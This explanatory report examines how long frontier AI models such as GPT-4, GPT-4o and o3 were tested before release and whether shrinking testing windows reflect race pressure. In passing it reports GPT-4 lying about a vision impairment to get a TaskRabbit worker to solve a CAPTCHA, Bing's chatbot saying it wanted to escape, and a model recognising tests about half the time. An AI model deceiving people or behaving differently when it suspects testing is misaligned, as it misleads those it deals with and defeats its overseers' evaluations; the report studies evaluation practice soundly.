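# Pre-deployment testing time for frontier AI models as an indicator of race pressure

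## What is a testing window, and why might a race shorten it?

Before an AI company releases a leading model, its own staff, and sometimes outside groups, test it for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards. Critics of the industry argue that the time testers get has shrunk, so the companies must be racing. They usually compare the six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, with the few days that the press reported in 2025 for some newer models.

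The inference may well be correct, but it skips some steps, and the number it rests on depends on when one starts counting. A *testing window* is the time from a tester's first access to a model until the model's release or the end of the tester's access, whichever comes first. Two testers of the same model can have very different windows, and neither window necessarily matches the time the developer took between finishing training and releasing the model to customers.

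### Who tests, and what they look for

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include models up to a year behind the state of the art.

Developers test their models in-house, and a small field of external evaluators also tests them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* includes an estimate of a few dozen such organisations worldwide. METR, a nonprofit, studies what models can do on their own over long tasks. Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests for biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests models, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. All of these evaluators depend on the developer for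 early access and for how long it lasts. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments, and NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law required outside testing.

There are three kinds of tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do in fields such as hacking or biology. Evaluators try to get the model's best performance, since a determined criminal may eventually reach it. This requires *elicitation*, which means trying prompts, tools or further training until the model shows the most it can do. It often also requires a *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Behavioural tests check for conduct that nobody asked for, such as lying or straying outside the assigned task. Safeguard tests check the protections around the model, often through *red teaming*, in which people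 or programs try to make the model fail or cause harm.

Capability testing can begin on an early *checkpoint*, a version of the model that engineers save partway through training. Safeguard testing can't begin until there are safeguards to test, so it tends to happen close to the release date and is the first to lose time when earlier work runs late.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and basic red teaming, which find the obvious faults. They usually lack time to design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed runs. Evaluators need these steps to tell whether a model that fails a test lacks the capability or whether they failed to elicit it.

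### From training to release: five clocks

Training begins with pretraining, a long, expensive run in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests, saving checkpoints as they go. Staff may start using a promising checkpoint for their own work long before outsiders see it. Testing overlaps with these stages. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the developer decides whether to release.

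Suppose a developer finishes the main training run of a new model on 2 March. On 1 April its engineers start using an early checkpoint to write code, while colleagues keep training the model to refuse dangerous requests. An outside evaluator gets access on 9 June. On 20 June the developer saves the final checkpoint, the version that customers will use. All testers hand in their results on 24 June, managers approve the release on 26 June, and the public gets the model on 30 June. A news story could report any of the five lengths below as the time the developer allowed for testing.

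| Clock | Starts | Stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training to release | 2 March | 30 June | 120 days |
| First internal use to release | 1 April | 30 June | 90 days |
| External access to release | 9 June | 30 June | 21 days |
| Final checkpoint to release | 20 June | 30 June | 10 days |
| Test results to release decision | 24 June | 26 June | 2 days |

If in-house testers began work in March, the company can truthfully say that it tested the model for almost four months, while a critic can point out that managers spent two days considering the results.

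The 120 days from the end of training are an upper limit on how long anyone could have tested the complete model. They may include weeks when nobody tested it, and "the end of training" is imprecise when further training continues almost until release.

Measuring time from the start of internal use matters for a different reason. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can do harm while only its developer has it: an employee could misuse it, the model could act against its developer's intentions, or a thief could copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. On that view, a test in June comes late for a model that staff have used since April, however long the test lasts. Anthropic began using a first version of its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026, and the public still could not use it four months later,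 according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. The post objects to such delays because a model that helps with AI research inside the company shapes its successors. It argues that delaying only the public release fails to guard against the risks of internal use, which is the more important step, and widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else can examine.

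The date of "release" is no clearer than the date of "the end of training". Anthropic gave a small group of cyber defence partners early access to its Mythos-class models. It made models of that class generally available in June, once stronger cyber safeguards were ready, according to chief executive Dario Amodei, as reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). The period is shorter if it is counted to the partners' first access than if it is counted to June, and some of the wait was spent building the safeguards rather than testing.

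Outside evaluators' access is easier to date, because developers and evaluators sometimes publish it. But miclchen warns in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that access and testing are different things. An AI model compiled that list with human spot checks, so it is more useful for finding sources than as an authority, but its dates for OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrate the difference. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, 22 days later. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 28 days after METR first had access. With periods this short, it also matters whether the count uses business days or calendar days. SecureBio's time with OpenAI's Astra model, as NPR reported it, was four business days or six calendar days.

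An evaluator can gain time by starting with an earlier checkpoint, but the developer may then change more of the model before release. Charnock and colleagues caution that over 20 business days a model may change so much that the tested version is a poor guide to the released one. In the invented case, the evaluator spends 11 of the 21 days on a version that no customer will ever use, and has four days with the final checkpoint before the results are due. Setting a minimum testing period involves the same difficulty. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal on the forum LessWrong, lists three possible starting points for a fixed period: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the one that the developer deploys.

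The last of the five clocks, from results to decision, may be the most informative, but reporters seldom have the dates for it. Paskov's cycle requires time for a fix and a second test, and two days is too short for either. After a serious finding on 24 June, managers would have to choose between postponing the launch and releasing a model with a known fault.

### Why a race should shorten the window

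*Race pressure* is the loss a developer expects, relative to its rivals, for each week it delays a release. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that in every week one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. If all the companies waited the same extra week, each would lose a week's sales but keep its place in the race. A company that waits alone would lose its place as well, so in Rodriguez's account, even companies that agree a slowdown would make AI safer do not want to go first. She notes that OpenAI included a version of this reasoning in its safety framework in 2025, when it said that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

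The leads at stake are short. Amodei said in November 2026 that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He was explaining why he called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run "substantial", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Constantin quotes him making a similar point earlier about the wait for the Mythos-class models: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Amodei was defending his company's record both times and had reason to make the sacrifice look large, but even without his word, it is plausible that the leading companies are close.

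Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning explains why race pressure would shorten testing. Early testing finds the obvious faults, and later weeks usually find fewer. Suppose a developer values what it would learn in the first week of testing at $80 million in avoided harm, the second week at $40 million, the third at $20 million and the fourth at $10 million. If each week of delay costs $15 million, it should test for three weeks. If a rival's approaching launch raises that cost to $30 million, it should stop after two. These figures are made up, and no company is known to calculate its testing time this way, but a higher cost of delay pushes any developer that weighs it against the benefits of testing toward a shorter window. The developer counts harm to outsiders only as far as it cares about that harm or expects to pay for it. The window would also shrink to two weeks if delay still cost $15 million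 a week but the value of the third week's findings fell to $12 million, perhaps because better tools found the same faults sooner. An observer who knows only that testing lasted two weeks therefore cannot tell whether the cost of delay rose or the value of further testing fell.

Companies can also choose to wait even when they expect waiting to hurt them. Anthropic has done so with its delays and with a rule, which Amodei announced that November, of waiting 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to help build the next one. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters story, described the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Yet Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported. One day's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence,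 but race pressure depends on what a developer expects to lose by waiting, and that expectation can be wrong.

When a US company holds a model back, its lead over foreign rivals may shrink by less than the length of the delay, because those rivals have less to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. The same article distinguishes holding models back from slowing down. A company that tests every model for an extra six months before release can keep training successors at full speed, so it can have long testing windows and still be racing.

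### Three separate questions

Inferring a race from short tests conflates three claims that need separate evidence: that the testing window shrank, that testing got worse, and that competition was the cause.

Dates can show whether the testing window shrank only if both windows are measured the same way and involve the same sort of tester and model. Comparing a developer's months of in-house work on one model with an outside group's week on another shows nothing about a trend. Minor updates need separate treatment because even Charnock and colleagues, who want evaluators to have more access, think a lighter arrangement may be enough for such updates.

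Whether testing got worse depends on how testers used the time. Charnock and colleagues equate longer access with more expert hours, but they assume a constant number of staff. With twice the staff or good automation, half the days might be enough. Testing can also get worse in a window of unchanged length because the models get harder to test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of AI agents working together. Models have also begun to recognise tests. Rodriguez says Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time, which leaves testers unsure how far to trust its good behaviour, however long the window is.

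Whether competition was the cause is the hardest question to settle, because the answer depends on what the developer would have done if its rivals had been further behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators work in a rush because the companies "have all the bargaining power". If he is right, part of outside evaluators' shortage of time has nothing to do with a race, because a company with no competitors could offer them the same four days.

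## How long was GPT-4 tested before release?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. During those months, OpenAI staff and about 50 outside experts tested the model while the company kept changing it. The only test of the released version for which OpenAI gave a date took place four days before the launch. The "six months" that critics compare with testing times for later models was a period of development that included testing.

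### What the six months counted

The dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Developers use system cards to report a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI almost certainly meant pretraining when it wrote "finished training". It then trained the model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it toward the ones they prefer. OpenAI also retrained the model on the faults that testers found. It said its launch preparations began in early August, so the whole period probably lasted a little over seven months.

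| Starting point | Time to release on 14 March 2023 |
|---|---|
| End of training and start of recruiting outside experts, August 2022 | 195 to 225 days, depending on the day in August |
| First use of an early version in Microsoft's Bing preview, about 7 February 2023 | 35 days |
| OpenAI's internal test of the launch version, 10 March 2023 | 4 days |
| First access for the Alignment Research Center, an outside evaluator | Unknown |

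The six months that OpenAI reported spending on GPT-4 before release included changing the model as well as testing it. In its launch post, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said it had spent "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4", meaning changing how it behaves, using lessons from adversarial testing and from ChatGPT. In April 2023, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* described more than six months of work across the organisation to make the model "safer and more aligned". The system card describes six months of "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration".

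The six-month figure is itself uncertain. The first version of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (15 March 2023), which includes the text of the system card, has "eight months" in the same sentence. The separate system card has six, with a new footnote saying that some safety work, such as testing earlier checkpoints, began sooner. Eight months before the launch was mid-July 2022, before training ended, so the longer figure may include those early tests. It may also come from counting every calendar month from August to March. OpenAI explained neither figure, and using eight months instead of six makes the baseline a third longer.

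### Who tested which version

The outside experts included academics, lawyers and security researchers. In *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for the Financial Times. She reported that the experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and that OpenAI paid most of her interviewees about $100 an hour. If 50 people each worked 10 to 40 hours, they put in between 500 and 2,000 hours in total. Ten full-time evaluators could do the same hours in between nine days and five weeks.

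Spreading those hours over months let OpenAI fix faults and have testers check the model again. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. Using these sources, it suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. OpenAI used the testers' findings to retrain the model. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations and other security testers told Murgia that its answers became considerably safer during testing. Roya Pakzad, who tested for bias in English and Farsi, still found overt stereotypes in later versions. Many of the testers thought OpenAI had done a rigorous job, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted "much more robust safety evaluations" before anyone connected such systems to the internet.

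Possibly none of this work involved the model that the public got. According to OpenAI, the experts used early versions and then precursors of the launch version, and its own staff ran the adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March, four days before release. OpenAI had already tested several similar versions, so four days would understate how long GPT-4 was tested. How far the earlier results carried over depends on how much the last rounds of training changed the model, which outsiders can't check.

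The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, had the narrower task of testing whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. It then gave the model tasks such as running a phishing attack on a particular person or installing a language model on a new server. In one task, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

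ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. It had access to several early versions but not the final one, and it could not fine-tune any of them (train them further for the task). OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had a longer context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and solved problems better, and that weaknesses of this sort had limited the earlier versions. It added that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement", so by OpenAI's own account the evaluation was incomplete when GPT-4 went on sale.

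ARC published its own account on 17 March, three days after the launch, according to the listing for METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). The system card's passage on ARC doesn't include dates for its access, so it provides no GPT-4 figure to compare to METR's 28 days with GPT-5.

### The version already in Bing

Some members of the public used GPT-4 before its release. On launch day Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, confirmed that its Bing search engine had been running the model. According to GeekWire, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi said that anyone who had used the new Bing preview in the previous five weeks had "already experienced an early version". Five weeks before launch was 7 February.

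During the preview, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape the search engine (Fortune, 2023). According to a later Wall Street Journal story, summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush the launch of a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4, but Microsoft went ahead.

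An even earlier public trial may have taken place in India. Fortune reported in February 2023 that users there appeared to have encountered the chatbot months before, and Semafor noted that Microsoft had not disclosed the test at first. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 alleged that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Indian Bing users in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft had written in 2023 that this board's review process covered GPT-4. Both accounts could be true if the review came after the trial. If the New Yorker is right, less than five months passed between the end of training and first public use.

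These episodes complicate GPT-4's reputation as the model that OpenAI held back until it was ready. Microsoft's customers used an early version while OpenAI was still working on its safeguards. The version that Bing's users had in February predated the launch version and had not been through the full period of work.

### A delay for safety, or time to build a product?

In April 2023, OpenAI said it had waited over six months to release GPT-4 so that it could better understand the model's capabilities, benefits and risks, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Opens Up Against AI Safety*. The magazine interpreted the statement as a reply to the open letter that had just called for a pause in giant AI experiments, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking patient.

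OpenAI gave a more specific reason in the system card's passage on what it called acceleration risk. It was worried about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", and said this was one of the reasons it spent six months before the launch. The concern was less about faults in GPT-4 than about how its release would affect other developers, who might hurry in response to an impressive new model.

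OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial form of the launch would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter launch. OpenAI noted that keeping quiet had shown limited effect in recent launches. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 despite the forecast that a later release would ease the race, and it did not say why it rejected the longer wait. Perhaps it judged that the benefit was too small, or that the drawbacks of waiting another six months were too great.

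The sceptical view is that OpenAI needed most of the time before release to turn GPT-4 into something people would pay for. A freshly pretrained model continues text, which makes it awkward to use as an assistant, and even the expert red teamers found the base version hard to work with. OpenAI says the training that follows pretraining makes a model "safer and more usable", so the same step serves both safety and the product. Even a company with no interest in safety would have wanted some of the measured gains. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, reported that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at telling facts from tempting falsehoods, but that a large gap opened after RLHF.

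Work on refusals could also help sell the model. *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023) argued that month that GPT-4's safety work gave OpenAI a competitive advantage, citing the company's claim that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. If so, the months before release are weak evidence of how much OpenAI was willing to sacrifice for safety.

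Two pieces of evidence count against the sceptics. OpenAI found that the base model scored as well on multiple-choice exams, on average, as the version after RLHF, so much of GPT-4's ability was in place by August 2022. Microsoft also evidently thought an early version was good enough for customers in February 2023. OpenAI could presumably have launched something similar then but chose not to, so the last five weeks before release look most like a voluntary delay. But the Bing preview's behaviour also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep working on the model. For the earlier months, nobody outside the company can separate the safety motive from the commercial one, because the same training served both.

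### GPT-4 as a baseline

The seven months are a usable baseline for the time from the end of pretraining to release, but a bad one for how long outside evaluators had access. The GPT-4 figures for access are 10 to 40 hours per expert, spread over several months, and an unknown period for ARC. These are the figures to compare with an evaluator's few days with a 2025 model. GPT-4's figure is also a few days if counted from the dated test of the launch version.

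GPT-4 also had a wide lead over other developers' published results when it came out. OpenAI reported a score of 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, compared with 70.7% for the best outside language model tested the same way. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the scores were 67.0% and 26.2%. These are OpenAI's own comparisons, and they exclude rivals' unreleased models. A lead that wide would have eased the race pressure on OpenAI, which is consistent with the long testing period.

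AI companies were already in a race in early 2023, though. ARC was evaluating both GPT-4 and Claude, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, in the same period. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware and training method out of its technical report, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety as its two reasons.

GPT-4's testing may also have taken a long time for reasons unrelated to competition. OpenAI was recruiting experts from scratch and building automated tests to compare checkpoints. It could reuse some of that work on later models, so testing them would probably have been quicker even without pressure from rivals.

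OpenAI had a large lead when it tested GPT-4, the testing methods were new, and the model was a big jump in ability. Any of these could have lengthened the schedule, and one model isn't enough to separate their effects or to show what was normal in 2023. If GPT-4's seven months were exceptional, later models could have shorter testing periods simply because they were more typical. A fairer comparison would need several models from before and after the competition tightened.

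## What did the press report about OpenAI's testing in 2024 and 2025?

Most claims that OpenAI's testing time fell sharply after GPT-4 trace back to two newspaper reports. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its tests for catastrophic risk into one week to launch GPT-4o, its new flagship model, on a date its leaders had already chosen. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, when it had previously given them months. Both times, OpenAI said its tests were adequate but did not deny that they were short. The Post's report is better evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry, but only the Financial Times had sources who attributed the hurry to competition.

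### One week for GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI adopted a Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists four areas in which staff test a model: hacking, persuasion, the ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model scores "high" in any of them, OpenAI does not release it until safeguards bring the score down to "medium". An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the results and advises OpenAI's leaders. GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the first major opportunity to apply these rules.

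Pranshu Verma and colleagues first reported in the Post on 12 July that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests on GPT-4o. The Sun Journal reprinted the article. Its three sources, who were familiar with the matter, stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and the company invited employees to a launch party in San Francisco before testing began. The testers completed the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three sources said. Staff expected GPT-4o to pass, so they objected less to the model than to how the company had treated its own rules.

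A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, defended the tests to the Post. He confirmed that they took one week and said this was enough to complete them, but he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again." He had foreseen the problem in April and raised it with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team held rehearsals and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand by, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

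OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. She said it had held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. OpenAI (2024) had already written, in a statement on 21 May for an AI summit in Seoul, that it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". The statement did not mention a shortage of time for GPT-4o, but it is the best corroboration of the Post's sources because the company volunteered it under its own name seven weeks before the story.

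### What the week measured

The week was probably the last stage of a longer process. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it ran its catastrophic-risk tests throughout training, with "a final sweep before model launch". It also gave outside red teamers access to successive versions from early March to late June, so the first of them started at least seven weeks before the launch. The Post counted only from when testers got access to a nearly finished model. Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, reported that staff had nine days to test the model's safety. A working week plus the weekends on either side is nine days, so both figures could describe the same period, and some of the same people may have supplied them.

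The longer process offers only limited reassurance. OpenAI asked the red teamers to concentrate on risks from speech, but the version it launched in May produced only text. OpenAI published the system card in August, four weeks after the Post's story, when it had reason to show how much testing it had done. The system card does not give separate dates for the four phases of red teaming, which began with 10 people and ended with 65. OpenAI counted more than 70 outside experts in May and more than 100 in August, so roughly 30 may have joined after the text launch.

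METR and Apollo Research did the work reported in the card only after that launch, so they apparently had no time to test before it. None of the Post's sources complained about this, though it is a more basic gap than a hurried week of testing.

OpenAI did spend longer testing the part of GPT-4o that it had postponed. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted that the voice feature had slipped to the autumn because of safety tests. One of OpenAI's persuasion studies for the voice version surveyed more than 3,800 people and asked for their opinions again a week later, so it could not have been completed in a one-week sweep. The company was evidently willing to delay part of GPT-4o while keeping to the May date for the rest.

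GPT-4o passed, with the advisory group rating it low risk in three areas and borderline medium in persuasion, where its text was more persuasive than professional writers' in three of twelve comparisons. Passing doesn't show that a week of testing was enough, because a rushed test is more likely to miss a capability than to detect one the model lacks. METR's later finding is better evidence, because METR tested the model separately and found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities it measured.

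### Why the launch date matters more than the week

A short testing period alone is weak evidence of pressure, because better tools can also shorten testing. Setting the launch date before any results are in is stronger evidence, because if the work runs late, managers must either delay the launch or cut testing.

Suppose engineers promise to finish a model by 1 April, and managers plan three weeks of testing before a launch on 22 April. The model arrives two weeks late, on 15 April. Managers who prioritise testing would move the launch to 6 May, while managers who prioritise the launch date would cut testing to one week. Both would have planned the same three weeks, so only their response to the delay shows which they prioritise.

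OpenAI's conduct looks more like the second kind. Nobody told the Post whether GPT-4o was late, but the preparedness team rehearsed so that it could start "the moment we have the model", and asked the advisory group to manage with less time. Everyone fitted their work around the date, even though people doing the testing objected. Their objections would be odd if a week had been all they needed.

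A fixed date also limits what testing can achieve, because test results are useful to a release decision only if they could change it. The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, since a bad result would have changed which version the public got. But the plan would have worked only if the testers found the fault within the week and the advisory group understood it in the time left. The Post's story includes no statement from Held or the representative on whether a bad result could also have delayed the release.

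The party is the most quoted detail, but it is probably the least important. Companies book venues early, and a company that was nearly sure its model would pass could sensibly plan a party and cancel it if necessary. The warning to the advisory group matters more, because that group's job was to advise leaders on whether the model needed changes.

This is evidence of pressure to launch, but not yet of *race* pressure. Nobody in the Post's story named a rival or explained why the leaders chose May. They could have chosen it because of a rival's expected launch, a marketing plan or a promise to investors. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator's letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the date "self-imposed", but a company may well set its own deadline because of what it expects its rivals to do.

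The problem also seems to be older than GPT-4o. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests, said in a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Unlike the Post's main sources, he gave his name. Complaints continued after the promise of more time. By October, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) were reporting in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* that staff thought the company had released its o1 model prematurely.

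### "Just days" for o3

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times published Cristina Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the text of which the blogger Goldbach (2025) reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Criddle that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate the newest models, compared with several months before, and that the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI was preparing to release o3, a model designed for complex reasoning, perhaps as early as the following week, and some testers had less than a week for their checks. One person testing o3 called the hurry "reckless" and said that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less.

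The reported testing time ran from a tester's first access to the expected release. Criddle's sources said "some" testers had "less than a week", but she did not say how many there were, whether they worked for OpenAI, or which tests they ran. Others may have had longer. She also warned that the release date might change, so the figure was partly a forecast.

Her sources said that GPT-4's testers had six months, which is plausible only if it means the period over which they worked part-time. Comparing that whole period with the shortest access to o3 makes the fall in testing time look as large as possible. The hours worked might have fallen much less, or not at all, but nobody has published the hours for o3.

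The same problem affects the report's most worrying claim, a GPT-4 tester's statement to Criddle that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The claim shows that calendar time can matter when a model is still changing, but not that finding such capabilities takes two months of work, so a test lasting days would not necessarily miss them. GPT-4's outside experts each spent only 10 to 40 hours on testing. Spread evenly over six months, that is about 3 to 13 hours in the first two months, which a full-time tester could complete in less than two days. The capabilities may also have been absent from earlier versions of the model.

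### Earlier versions and missing tests

Criddle also reported a concern that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept improving the model before release. OpenAI referred to "near-final" versions in its safety reports. A former member of its technical staff said releasing a different model from the one evaluated was "bad practice", and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. Neither side offered measurements. The practice is not evidence that testing has declined since 2023, because GPT-4's outside testers had also worked on earlier versions.

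The complaint about fine-tuning is more serious. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous biology may still have the knowledge, so OpenAI had promised to fine-tune special versions of its models to test how much they could do. According to Goldbach's copy of the report, OpenAI had done so only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model, and had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after such training. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result only for GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who spoke on the record, said that companies that skip these tests might be underestimating the worst risks of their models.

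GPT-4o had received this kind of test. OpenAI trained a research-only version to answer biological questions without refusing, then compared how well experts and novices did with that version, with the ordinary one and with the internet. GPT-4o, notorious for its one-week test, therefore apparently had a more demanding biology test than some of its successors, regardless of how much testing time they had. Cost may partly explain the omission. People familiar with the tests told Criddle that the work required outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power, and a few more weeks before release would not cover the cost of any of these.

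### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI told the Financial Times that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating tests. OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that testing got shorter, but disagree about why and about what was lost. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

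A few days later an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about the politics of AI, that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". The spokesperson pointed to a new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published that day. Adler welcomed the update overall but criticised OpenAI for using it to drop its promise to test fine-tuned versions.

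OpenAI did not say how many days automation had saved, or on which tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether automation accounts for all of the reduction or a small part. Automation also does not address the complaint about fine-tuning, because running existing tests faster does not create the missing ones. OpenAI responded to that complaint by saying that experts have not agreed on how to run such tests and that it was confident in its own methods.

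### Who blamed competition?

Criddle attributed the phrase "competitive pressures" to people familiar with the matter, and named Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as OpenAI's rivals. Windows Central's retelling, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, added the Chinese company DeepSeek, which does not appear in the text that Goldbach copied.

The o3 tester gave a slightly different reason, which was that OpenAI wanted the technology out faster because there was more demand for it. A company without rivals would also want to satisfy impatient customers, although it would lose less by making them wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Criddle on the record that companies were "under lots of pressure to race each other". He was explaining why they would keep making their models more capable and did not claim to know how OpenAI had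 scheduled the tests of o3.

What the eight sources said about testing time deserves more weight than what they said about motive. People who run tests know how long they had but may not know why their leaders chose a particular date, and Criddle did not identify any of the eight as having helped to choose it.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later gave a different explanation. In a memo quoted in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* (2026), he wrote that the company was training models much more quickly and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". A shorter release cycle, the gap between one model and the next, leaves less time to test each model unless the tests overlap. OpenAI may have sped up its training because of its rivals, in which case Chen and Criddle's sources would both be right.

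### How reliable are the two reports?

Three people spoke against the company to the Post, eight to the Financial Times, and an unknown number to Fortune. Some may have spoken to more than one publication. Testers usually want more time, and unhappy employees are more likely than contented ones to call a reporter. But talking was risky. According to Grassley's letter, whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI used illegally restrictive confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's own statements support the central claim in each report, which matters more than the number of sources.

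The rest of the coverage adds little, because most of it repeats the same two articles, sometimes in more dramatic terms. Chivers (2025) wrote in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* that the company now "gives just days", but left out that the figure of less than a week for o3 applied only to some testers. Grassley wrote that employees had admitted that OpenAI "skirted" its safety protocols, but the only person who used that word in the Post's story was the preparedness representative, who was denying it.

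Neither report gives the date on which any tester first got a model, OpenAI saved the final version, or its leaders set the launch day. After the Post's story, five Democratic senators led by Brian Schatz asked OpenAI about its safety work, as ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024) reported. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, assured them that it applied "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", according to Bloomberg (2024), but this was less informative than those three dates for GPT-4o would have been.

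Both newspapers also investigated only OpenAI. If competition was shortening OpenAI's tests, Google, Meta and xAI should have felt similar pressure, but neither report gives testing times for them. Obsolete pointed out that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a safety report, but that doesn't show how long Google had tested the model.

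## How much time have outside evaluators had?

Evaluators' reports and developers' system cards give some of the access periods that the two newspapers left out. In most of these cases, outside evaluators had between a few days and four weeks before release. The known periods are too few, and the tests too different, to show that evaluators' time has been shrinking. There is better evidence that developers now let some evaluators see more. In 2026 METR also began working inside Anthropic on a schedule that did not depend on a launch.

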